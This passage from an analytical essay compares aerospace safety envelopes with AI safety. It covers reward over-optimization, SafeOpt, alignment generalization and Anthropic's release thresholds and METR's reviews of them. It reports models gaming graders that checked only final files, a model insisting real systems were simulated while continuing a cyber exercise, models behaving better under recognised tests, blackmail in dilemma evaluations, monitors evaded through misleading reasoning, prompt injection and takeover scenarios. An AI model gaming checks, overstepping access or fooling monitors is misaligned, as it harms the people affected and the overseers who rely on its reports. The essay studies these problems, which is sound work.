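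A small q may not help much either. Kwa and colleagues prove that, when errors are independent of true quality and have much heavier tails, raising the minimum score for choosing an option eventually returns the average true reward to where it started, because almost all the highest-scoring options owe their scores to error. In that case, a designer who lowers q far enough accepts greater possible harm for no benefit.

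### Pessimistic scoring

A limit on distance restricts all movement away from the reference equally, even where the proxy is reliable. Pessimistic scoring instead lowers each option's score according to how uncertain that score is. One way to estimate the uncertainty is to train several reward models and measure how much they disagree.

Suppose eight of ten reward models give an answer a score of 2, and the other two give it −2, for an average of 1.2. All ten give a second answer a score of 1. Averaging favours the first answer, but a developer who suspects that the eight have been fooled would prefer the second. Hahami and colleagues derive a general rule for the adjusted score:

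−β × ln(average of exp(−score / β))

With β = 1, the first answer falls to about −0.46 and the second stays at 1. A very large β gives the plain average, and a β close to zero gives the lowest of the ten scores. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the rule becomes the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. Researchers had already used all three versions as rules of thumb.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measure uncertainty with a single extra network. They train it on typical answers to predict the reward model's internal features, and subtract its prediction error from the reward. On school mathematics problems, choosing the best of 512 answers by reward alone gave 71.5 per cent accuracy, down from a peak of 79.3 per cent with fewer answers. Subtracting the prediction error raised accuracy with 512 answers to 81.1 per cent.

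On a harder set of problems, unlike those used to train the extra network, the reward model alone scored 1.7 per cent and the combination scored 11 per cent. Ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer scored 22.1 per cent. Using the reward model therefore made results worse on these problems, and a moderate amount of caution could not fix that.

Pessimism also reduces the range of behaviour that the data must cover. Without it, the proxy might overrate any behaviour missing from the data, so a guarantee requires data on every behaviour the optimizer could choose. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, show for a simplified setting that a pessimistic method needs good coverage only of the behaviour it is meant to match. They train several models on separate parts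 of the data and favour answers on which the models agree.

Disagreement among models cannot reveal a mistake they all share. In the planner experiments, subtracting the disagreement among five scorers raised the drawer result from 504 to 801 with the program's labels, but only from 216 to 261 with the person's labels. All five scorers had learned from the same comparisons, and their disagreement understated the true error by a factor of up to 2.8.

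### SafeOpt

SafeOpt is an algorithm for tuning machines without trying dangerous settings. It is the closest counterpart in machine learning to extending a flight envelope, because it tests the real system at every step. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) applies it to robots and describes its two aims as enlarging the set of settings known to be safe and finding the best setting within it. At each step, the algorithm tests a known-safe setting whose results are still very uncertain.

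It relies on a smoothness assumption, for which the user has to supply a Lipschitz constant L, the fastest rate at which safety can change as the setting changes. If a test shows that safety at one setting is at least s, and the minimum acceptable level is h, then every setting within a distance (s − h) / L of that setting is safe too.

Suppose a controller has one dial, the minimum acceptable safety level is 2, and safety can change by at most 3 per unit on the dial. A test at 5 gives a safety level of at least 8, so the algorithm can go up to 5 + (8 − 2) / 3 = 7. A test at 7 gives at least 5, which extends the safe set to 8. A test at 8 gives at least 2.6, which extends it only to 8.2. The steps get shorter as the algorithm nears the boundary.

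If safety can actually change by 10 per unit, the step from 7 to 8 could lower it from 5 to −5. Choosing L = 10 would prevent that but limit the first step to 0.6 units. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) reports that the worst-case constant is typically so large that the safe set cannot grow. SafeOpt also never crosses an unsafe gap, so it misses any better setting on the other side.

SafeOpt's published guarantee often doesn't apply to the software that people run. The method needs upper and lower limits on safety at every setting, and calculating them according to the theory requires facts about the unknown function that people usually don't have. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues knew of no implementation that had used the theoretical limits (*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, 2024). *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema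 and colleagues, 2026) reports that most practical work sets these limits at a fixed two or three standard deviations instead. It also cites a team that reported safety violations after choosing the wrong settings for its statistical model.

Researchers have fixed some of these problems. Fiedler and colleagues offer a version of the method whose safety depends only on the Lipschitz constant and a bound on measurement noise. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025) extends the method to heavy-tailed noise, provided that engineers can generate realistic samples of it.

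People have used SafeOpt and related methods successfully on quadrotors and walking robots. But Stenger and colleagues reviewed hardware studies, both with and without safety constraints, and found that most tuned fewer than 10 parameters. A language model has billions of parameters, and its developers can rarely measure safety directly at each step.

### Objections to limiting the distance

Some researchers think KL divergence is the wrong measure of how far a model has moved. Gao and colleagues note that a model can change in ways that increase KL divergence without affecting the reward, while a very small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour substantially. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, argue that the usual penalty restricts each word choice too tightly. They instead measure distance inside the reward model, where answers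 that exploited its flaws were outliers. This distance is more relevant if it holds up, but it comes from the reward model whose mistakes it is supposed to catch.

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) make a more basic objection in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They argue that keeping a model near its reference hides the question of what it should be optimizing. The planner results support this objection. With the person's labels, the calibrated rule protected the robot by switching off the search and scored 852, while a perfect scorer would have allowed 1,090. No limit could have closed this gap, because the scorer lacked the necessary information.

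Wang and colleagues train without an explicit KL penalty and change the reward instead. They consider a range of rewards close to the learned one and minimize the largest regret, the gap between the chosen policy and the best policy for the same reward. Suppose one answer is worth 1 whichever reward is right, and another is worth either 5 or 0. Ordinary pessimism picks the first answer because its worst value is 1 rather than 0. But the first answer's regret could be as high as 4, while the second's is at most 1, so minimizing the largest regret favours the second.

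In their tests, which again used a gold model in place of people, this method reached a peak gold reward of 1.43. PPO, a standard training method, reached 1.20, and planning for the worst value reached 0.79, so too much pessimism was worse than none. The method drops the penalty but still needs a limit, because developers have to decide how wrong the learned reward might be. One version uses KL divergence to adjust this allowance for error during training.

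## Why physical envelopes may not carry over to optimizers that search

Engineers usually assume that the load on a structure does not depend on where the structure is weak. A storm, for example, is no more likely to strain a badly made joint than a good one. The reliability index for the timber beam likewise treats load and strength as independent. An optimizer breaks this assumption because it selects the cases that its proxy overrates. Learned systems also lack a theory that predicts when they will fail, and they may behave differently when tested.

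### Search as an adversarial load

Suppose a reward model hugely overrates 1 bad answer in 1,000 and ranks every other answer correctly. Someone who picks an answer at random gets an overrated one 0.1 per cent of the time. An optimizer that scores 1,000 answers and keeps the highest gets one whenever the batch contains any, which happens 63 per cent of the time (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). With 5,000 answers, the chance is over 99 per cent. The reward model is equally accurate in all three cases, so its accuracy on random samples is a poor guide to what will happen under search.

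Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, found milder cases in its own training records. In an assessment published in September 2026, it reports using a classifier to flag training episodes in which a model recognized a constraint and then argued its way around it. The classifier flagged about 2 to 4 per cent of episodes, depending on the model and the stage of training. In 42 per cent of one model's flagged episodes, the model reasoned that the tests would not check for the violation. In one example, it broke an instruction about how to do a task because the grader checked only the final file. Another 13 per cent of the flagged episodes involved loopholes in the rules. The rates did not rise during training, which suggests that training was not steadily reinforcing the habit, but the models were clearly finding gaps in the grading.

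When an optimizer's search could find a system's weak points, engineers can prove a limit that holds in every possible case instead of estimating the risk in a typical one. Manheim's braking rule holds whatever the driving software chooses, and a quantilizer's bound on harm holds however wrong its proxy is. Limits on divergence from a reference policy are weaker but also restrain the search. Proving a limit works well where engineers can state the danger as a measurable quantity, such as the gap between two cars. Nobody has found a similar quantity that separates a language model's harmful actions from its harmless ones.

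### Missing strength models

Wing designers work with a short list of loads and a theory that predicts where the wing will break. A language model's input is text, and almost any feature of that text might affect its behavior. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a fictional scenario in which an AI has an opportunity to sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, a variable few engineers would have thought to test.

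Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, have tried to supply the missing theory. Anthropic's team long aimed to break models down into understandable parts and explain how the parts produce behaviour. Lindsey reports that the team now focuses on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months (*Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026). Google DeepMind's team described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Both teams still expect to produce useful tools, but neither is close to calculating the point at which a model would fail.

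Lindsey also worries that it is becoming harder to monitor models by reading their written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. A flight-test team would have a similar problem if its instruments became less reliable as the aircraft flew faster.

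But engineers have often managed without a complete theory. The Air Corps, for instance, based its safety factor of 1.5 on experience with aircraft already flying. Similar experience can support a limit for learned systems too, as long as they stay within the conditions in which that experience was gained.

Troynikov, commenting in an online discussion of engineering and AI safety, suggests concentrating on physical quantities that people already understand, such as the computing power and electricity a model uses. Engineers could build a switch that cuts power to a data centre and show that it works, even if they could not predict what the model inside would do. Such a switch would be worth having, but electricity use is a poor measure of danger because a model can do a lot of harm with very little. Someone would also have to notice the danger in time, and the switch would not stop a copy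 of the model running elsewhere.

### Systems that respond to tests

A wing bends by the same amount whether or not anyone is measuring it, but a language model receives information about its surroundings and may behave differently depending on whether it classifies them as real.

Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its models gained access to real organizations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious case, the model repeatedly stated that everything around it was simulated, despite strong evidence that it was not. When Anthropic showed pieces of that evidence to separate copies of the model, without the history of the exercise, the copies were much more likely to identify the systems as real. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning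 had been biased towards continuing its task.

Anthropic's tests before release had not warned of misbehaviour this severe. None of its cybersecurity exercises had both given the model conflicting signs about whether its surroundings were real and left it no permitted way to succeed. The company later built simulated versions of the incidents and tried them on newer models, which acted harmfully less often. Whenever these models did act harmfully, they stated, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. It is therefore unclear how they would behave if they mistook a real system for a simulation. Anthropic suggests that models may lean towards assuming they are in a simulation when uncertain, because so much of their training takes place in simulations.

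The opposite mistake is also possible, because a model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in use. As with the booster joint, 299 tests without a failure would normally show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100. Suppose a model recognizes nine tests in ten and always behaves well in those. The same 299 successes then show only that it fails at most about 1 time in 10 when it doesn't recognize a test. If it recognizes every test, they show nothing about how it behaves at other times.

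Engineers have faced a version of this problem before. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them, which researchers discovered by measuring emissions on the road. Developers can similarly monitor models during real use. Anthropic found that its new live monitors, which can block actions, reliably caught the kinds of behaviour seen in the incidents. But another monitor, which reviewed the model's reasoning afterwards, missed almost all of the most serious incident because the reasoning described the systems as simulated. Without the reasoning, it flagged about half of the model's actions. A monitor gives better protection if the system it watches cannot influence its readings.

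### Achiam and Byrnes on specifications

Joshua Achiam of OpenAI argued in 2021 that AI developers should adopt the safety practices of other engineering fields, and called rejecting those practices one of the dumbest mistakes smart people had ever made. In 2022 he called for a specification hundreds of pages long that set out the behaviour and acceptable error for each application.

Byrnes (2026) quotes these remarks and replies to them in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Byrnes spent several years as a physicist at an engineering firm, where some of his colleagues built missile guidance systems and others built an instrument for the Parker Solar Probe, a spacecraft that flies through the Sun's outer atmosphere.

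As he describes it, high-reliability engineering begins with knowing exactly what a device must do and the conditions it will face, including any adversaries. Engineers then build a model that predicts the whole device's performance from the tolerances of its parts. They run many kinds of test and compare the measurements with its predictions, because a mismatch may reveal something the model has left out. Even then, they don't rely on the device until it has passed realistic full-scale tests, if such tests are possible. All this depends on careful assembly, on people who do the work properly when nobody is watching, and on organizations that investigate near-misses.

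Byrnes thinks the first step is impossible for an AGI. Engineers can specify that a sensor must deliver a measurement every few milliseconds, with noise below a set limit. But suppose someone asks an AGI to found a company and make as much money as Jeff Bezos did. When Bezos started Amazon in 1994, nobody could have specified how to run its cloud-computing business, because that kind of business did not exist yet. The AGI would be valuable because it could do things its owners could not describe in advance. It would also make too many decisions, too quickly, for people to check them.

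Byrnes argues against specifying only what the AGI must not do, such as break the law, because a capable system will find loopholes in the letter of any list, however long. He adds that if developers could make it follow the spirit of a list, they could replace the list with "Don't do bad things." This distinction between letter and spirit seems too sharp, because a long list of examples can help convey the spirit of a rule, much as past court cases help people interpret a law. One commenter on the essay proposes the methods of safety engineer Nancy Leveson, in which designers specify the outcomes they want to prevent and the states that could lead to them. To protect a device from lightning, for instance, they would treat being outdoors in a thunderstorm as a state to avoid. This requires much less than writing a rule for every action, but someone still has to recognize the dangerous states.

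Another commenter points out that developers already write long specifications of how chatbots should respond to questions about weapons, medicine and many other subjects. Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, considers most current language models fairly well aligned, meaning they mostly behave as people would want. He is very worried about future models, however. Achiam's advice therefore seems sound for systems whose uses people can list.

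Byrnes still thinks developers need the understanding that high-reliability engineering provides. The solar probe's instrument had to work the first time it entered the Sun's outer atmosphere, though tests could reproduce only some of the conditions there. AGIs would likewise have to behave well the first time they had a chance to seize power permanently. He expects the specification and tests would have to concern an AGI's motives more than its actions, but he does not know what they would look like. He also doubts that AI companies have the ability, time or even desire to do this work.

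### Before and after an AI could overpower people

In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that developers have to align an AI before it, or a group of AIs, becomes able to kill everyone, and that the alignment has to hold afterward. Developers can run as many experiments as they like beforehand, but the conditions that matter most will still be new.

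They compare this to testing a co-worker, Bob, by making him the pretend dictator of a town before giving him control of a country. Bob knows that the townspeople can still stop him, so his good behaviour reveals little about what he would do with an army. The test can still rule Bob out, since nobody should give him a country if he abuses even pretend power.

Developers could try to make the test more realistic by convincing an AI that it really could take over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this works only on an AI weak enough to fool. A stronger one that had built its own weapon or escape route would understand its situation as the weaker one did not. To predict the stronger AI's behavior from the weaker one's, developers would need a theory of how an AI's thinking changes as it becomes more capable, and they could not test that theory where it mattered. Yudkowsky and Soares think the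 same difficulty applies to plans for several superintelligent AIs to police one another.

Newton's mechanics shows how far a well-tested theory can fail outside the conditions where it was tested. For a spacecraft travelling at 17 kilometres per second, Newton's formula for kinetic energy is wrong by about two parts in a billion. At nine-tenths of the speed of light, it gives less than a third of the true value. Before Einstein, one of the few signs of trouble was a small unexplained shift in Mercury's orbit. The example is a fair warning about extrapolation, but it also shows that researchers can detect a theory's errors when its predictions are precise enough. AI researchers have few theories that make such precise predictions.

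Yudkowsky asks for less certainty than aircraft engineers aim for. In *AGI Ruin*, an earlier essay, he writes that he would accept a powerful AGI that performed one crucial task with a less than 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. He thinks almost all the difficulty is in getting the chance of killing everyone below near-certainty. The dispute is therefore more about whether current methods provide any safety margin than about how large that margin should be.

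In *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), Carlsmith also focuses on "dangerous inputs", situations in which an AI could successfully act against people. But in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), he argues that developers have more room for error than Yudkowsky and Soares suggest. If an AI were pursuing a long-term goal as hard as it could, even a small flaw in the goal might be disastrous. Developers can aim instead for an AI that follows instructions and refuses to act against people. Its motives could be strange as long as it refused in the dangerous situations it actually met. He notes that image classifiers make mistakes no person would make and can still be reliable enough to use.

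This reduces what developers have to show, much as an operating envelope reduces the conditions an aircraft has to withstand. Developers still have to extrapolate, because they can't safely reproduce the most dangerous situations. Carlsmith accepts that ensuring good behaviour on the first critical attempt is still a problem, and that strange motives make that behaviour harder to predict. An AI with long-term goals might also find a harmful plan that its refusals don't cover.

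### Gradual steps and narrow reliability

A more hopeful argument is that AI will improve gradually, so developers can find and fix problems in each model before they build a slightly stronger one. Flight-test teams work this way. Byrnes replies that if a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere, testing one with a tenth of the planned yield, then two-tenths and so on, would not make the full-sized weapon any safer.

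His point holds whenever crossing a threshold is disastrous and approaching it gives no warning. Suppose the dangerous yield is equally likely to lie anywhere up to ten times the planned one. A single test at the planned yield then has a 10 per cent chance of disaster, and so does working up to that yield in ten smaller steps. Small steps reduce the risk only if people learn something along the way that would make them stop. Physicists at Los Alamos addressed the real fear by calculation, and concluded that burning air would lose energy faster than it produced it.

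Whether AI would show warning signs is therefore crucial. Anthropic had seen milder forms of reckless behaviour and biased reasoning in its models before the cybersecurity incidents, and it calls the incidents valuable warning shots. That supports the gradual approach for these failures. But the warnings did not show how severe the later behaviour would be, and they came from models trying to complete their assigned tasks. They are weaker evidence about a model that behaves well until it has an opportunity to take power. Such a model would resemble aircraft B, whose damping stayed constant until just before flutter.

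Another commenter argues that reliability on narrow tasks, such as responding correctly to a certain kind of hacking attempt 99.99 per cent of the time, is worthwhile, just as making individual cars safer is worthwhile even though it does not solve every problem of road traffic. Byrnes compares this narrow reliability to that of a car engineered for a warm, dry indoor track at under 10 kilometres per hour. The car might be extremely reliable on that track but fail at high speed in cold rain. He argues that language models have a similar weakness, because people can still find unusual prompts that get past their safety training.

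Each is right about different uses. If people can keep a system on the indoor track, its reliability there is enough. One commenter suggests confining the most capable AIs to narrow work such as proving theorems, where they can be very useful without acting on the rest of the world. Byrnes expects strong economic pressure to use AI far more widely, including to run whole companies for years without supervision.

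Developers might also build a reliable system from many unreliable copies of a model. If three copies each independently make a wrong decision once in 1,000 times, a majority of them will be wrong about three times in a million. But copies of the same model are likely to make the same mistakes, and if they always do, the majority will be wrong once in 1,000 times. The Lufthansa A321 had this kind of shared failure when two stuck sensors outvoted the working one.

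### How far alignment training generalizes

Much of this dispute depends on whether good behaviour learned in one kind of situation carries over to others. Kutasov and colleagues tested this with fictional dilemmas in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 further in different ways and measured how often it misbehaved. Training data is measured in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

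| Extra training | Tokens (millions) | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 | 15% |
| The same dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | 30 | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 | 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | 3 | 0–1% |

The last result is the most encouraging. The model only gave advice in conversation during that training and had to act for itself in the test, yet the training worked as well as training on a set of test-like dilemmas 28 times as large. The model trained on advice also did best overall on a separate audit of a wider range of misbehaviour. In other experiments, training on documents about how Claude should behave and stories about AIs behaving well cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. The benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

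Training on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test score but did not reduce misbehaviour on the audit. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes a problem harder to detect without removing it. EASA discourages blanket correction factors for similar reasons.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, also found useful transfer. They had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer audits, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. However, researchers already knew how to measure these problems.

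Other evidence is less reassuring. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that some methods transferred and others did not. They do not fully understand why their methods worked, and ran most of their experiments on smaller or older models. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models given identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on documents they had seen earlier. The training examples did not determine how the models would behave elsewhere, just as data from the shuttle's warmer flights did not establish which curve was right at 31°F.

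Economists have begun to study how to train an agent whose behaviour in new situations is uncertain. In the model in *Training for Alignment* (Gao and Wolitzky, 2026), a principal can train an agent in only some situations, and the agent partly adjusts its preferences to fit the training. Suppose the agent's actions are always 2 units too high, and training moves its bias halfway towards whatever the principal teaches. Teaching the correct action leaves the agent 1 unit too high in untrained situations. Teaching an action 2 units too low removes that error but creates one in the trained situations. Some overcorrection can therefore be worthwhile if the principal knows how the agent will generalize.

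If the principal knows much less about the agent's possible biases and prepares for the worst, the value of generalization can disappear. The best policy is then to train directly in the situations where training does the most good. That policy is hard to apply to an AI that could overpower people, because nobody can safely train it in the situations that matter most.

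## Release decisions for advanced AI models

When an AI company releases a model, millions of people may use it in ways that nobody tested. If the model does something seriously harmful in one conversation in a million, a test of 10,000 conversations has about a 1 per cent chance of revealing the problem, but a service that handles 10 million conversations a day will have about ten such cases daily. The company has to extrapolate from its tests, much as NASA did before Artemis II. Many developers have published policies that describe which abilities would make a model dangerous and what they will do when a model has them.

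### Capability thresholds

An aircraft's limits apply to the conditions in which it flies, while AI companies' safety policies mostly set limits on what a model can do. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine had capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for holding back a release, and eight gave conditions for halting development. Under OpenAI's policy at the time, a model that reached the "High" threshold needed safeguards before release, and one that reached "Critical" also needed them during development.

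Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, has four thresholds:

| Threshold | What the models could do | What Anthropic plans to do |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use them | Keep or strengthen its filters, access controls and security |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need | Extend those protections to more uses and warn policymakers of specific dangers |
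| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | Report on the models' abilities, tendencies and monitoring |
| Automated research | Replace all of Anthropic's researchers, or dramatically speed up AI progress | Improve security, log and analyse all critical development work, and test the models' alignment |

A company whose model crosses a capability threshold can usually still release it if the safeguards are good enough, whereas a pilot who reaches a speed limit has to slow down. The release decision therefore depends on tests of the safeguards as well as tests of the model.

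Until February 2026, Anthropic had committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. It now separates its own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It argues that if careful companies paused while others continued, the least careful would determine how fast AI develops. Aircraft manufacturers face less of this problem because regulators hold them all to the same factor of safety. Anthropic thinks the best solution would be for outside bodies to judge every leading developer's safety arguments.

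In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset some people, but pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy. That was a weakness of the earlier versions too. Similarly, Mulloy's launch constraint on the shuttle's boosters gave little protection because he could waive it himself.

### How much margin is enough

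Anthropic's May 2025 policy included a qualitative margin, allowing the company to release a model without stronger safeguards if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. The four current thresholds have no numerical buffer, though Anthropic suggests it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds for automated research.

To choose a buffer, a company needs to know how much a model's abilities might grow between tests. Suppose it scores models on a dangerous skill, danger begins at 80 points, and a score can be wrong by 3 points. Its last three models scored 50, 55 and 60. If each new model gains 5 points, adding safeguards at 70 leaves enough room. But if a new model could gain 25 points, the company would have to add them at 52 (80 − 25 − 3), and two of its models have already passed that score.

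Tests on today's model cannot show how large the next jump will be. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists, as one limitation of its misalignment assessment, that models may change suddenly as they grow.

The tests can also stop working as models improve. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated, meaning that models scored too near the top for the tests to distinguish between them. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also found that research abilities were becoming harder to measure. A company in this position may know that a model is close to a threshold without knowing how close.

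### Anthropic's research threshold

Anthropic considers its automated-research threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also considers the threshold met if it observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate and automation plausibly explains much of the increase. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and methods that use it three times as efficiently, for a combined factor of 9. At double the rate, a year would bring two years' progress, or a factor of 81.

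Researchers would have to work much more than twice as fast to reach this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that their methods would have to improve two to three times as fast, because growth in computing power contributes the rest of the progress. If experiments need labour and computing power in equal measure, the boost to labour has to be the square of that, or four to nine times. She raises the figure to about ten because the easiest discoveries run out sooner. She considers this estimate very uncertain, but if it is even roughly right, AI will already have changed how a company works by the time the company reaches the threshold.

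Anthropic's public risk report in August described a considerable speed-up from AI, but put it at less than a factor of 2. A private version of the report was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low. But the company also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

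METR read both versions and concluded that the public one understated the acceleration. It calculated that one of the private report's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That seems fair, because if the error in the estimate had a standard deviation of 0.2, there would be a 44 per cent chance that the true figure was above 2. The public wording was accurate about the central estimate but did not show how close the decision was.

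In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

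METR also spent eleven weeks investigating the acceleration, reviewing internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing, and interviewing about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

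The published figures are quite uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main estimate as 1.9, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR had further evidence, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of what METR's staff had found most informative, because it could help other developers go faster. That reason is understandable, but readers have to take METR's word for the strongest part of the case.

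Anthropic, meanwhile, was preparing to sell shares to the public. In a filing on the same question on 26 October, it warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later it added that this had already occurred, and said it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, in its technical description of the newly released Claude Mythos 5.2, it wrote that it did not think this model met the threshold, although it was uncertain. The next day it announced that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what its current models had shown. Both statements can be true, because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the direction of the company's research.

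Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation, thought the threshold had already been crossed on observed progress alone. Even so, acting on a forecast was sensible. Flight-test engineers slow down when the damping trend points towards flutter, before the damping reaches zero. Benchmarks give an especially late warning here, because the research that produced a model is over by the time anyone measures the result. But flight-test engineers know in advance what they will do when the trend turns bad, whereas Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications" of its announcement. Zinner notes that the company did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when.

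### Who reviews the decision, and who has to prove what

The independent team that examined Orion's heat shield finished its work well before the crew flew. METR's reviews of the August risk report came out in October and November, at least three months after Anthropic first had the models. The reviews were useful checks on Anthropic's reasoning but came too late to serve as a launch review.

The reviewers' independence also had limits. The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was based only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. METR had much better access when it investigated research speed, and could disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence. METR took no payment, although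 Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

Anthropic recommends that a developer above a threshold "make a strong argument" that its models will not cause catastrophic harm. On paper, this puts the burden of proof on the party that wants to proceed, as NASA's rules normally do. An outside reviewer can find the argument inadequate, as METR (2026) did in May when it reviewed Anthropic's February report on automated research. METR criticized the small sample and the wording of a staff survey, and thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

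Once progress has doubled, the threshold for automated research requires only that automation be a plausible cause, so uncertainty about the cause favours caution. But uncertainty about whether progress had doubled worked against caution in August, when Anthropic treated an estimate just below 2 as falling short of the threshold. An explicit buffer, such as acting at an estimated 1.5, would have avoided that argument.

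### Do releases normalize deviance?

*What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation* (April 2026) argues that AI companies are repeating the mistakes that led to Challenger. In its account, each release without a catastrophe makes the next inadequately tested release seem acceptable, just as each safe flight made O-ring erosion seem acceptable. The essay claims that during Apollo, by contrast, NASA skipped no step and never changed a milestone because of the schedule.

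That claim about Apollo is wrong, since NASA sent Apollo 8 to the Moon without a lunar module because the module was delayed. A careful programme can change the order of its tests, as long as it reassesses what the next flight will depend on.

The essay's main complaint about Anthropic is partly right. In 2023 the company promised to define a fourth AI Safety Level (ASL-4), including its dangerous capabilities and safeguards, before training models that required ASL-3. The essay, published in April 2026, objects that ASL-4 was still undefined. Anthropic had defined a higher threshold for weapons, called CBRN-4, by May 2025, and in February 2026 it stopped organizing its recommendations around safety levels. This change makes the demand for a definition out of date but hardly answers the complaint, because Anthropic replaced the scheme instead of completing it.

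In another example from the essay, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to help debug the software that was testing it, and acknowledged the risk that a misaligned model could influence its own evaluation. According to the essay, no company had a rule for when this is acceptable. Anthropic's July policy addresses this risk by recommending very high standards of evidence when AI systems do much of the work behind a risk assessment. But this is one of the industry-wide recommendations that Anthropic does not promise to follow if other companies don't.

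Anthropic has also revised its policy often. It lists three updates between April and May 2026, and a fourth followed in July. By August it had changed the thresholds for both automated research and novel weapons. Frequent changes can mean that standards are slipping, but they can also correct mistakes. For instance, the current research threshold covers the acceleration before full automation, which METR said the February report had overlooked. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz expects companies to change or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it and seems harmless, and wants them to honour it anyway. Anthropic did announce in November that it had met a threshold, but a better test of his prediction will come when honouring one would delay an important release.

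In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, Willison (2025) quotes a narrower argument that Johann Rehberger made that year about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that a model will read. Companies increasingly let models act on such material without human oversight because "it worked last time". Rehberger warns that they mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security.

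Anthropic's August report illustrates this danger. According to the blog post on the report, Anthropic took eleven months to notice a gap in its classifiers, the filters meant to stop people from getting help with weapons. During those months, people could easily have taken the lack of any known problem as evidence that the filters worked. When Anthropic found the gap, it disclosed it and raised its estimate of the past risk, though only to "low". NASA and Thiokol, by contrast, found reasons to accept each new kind of O-ring damage.

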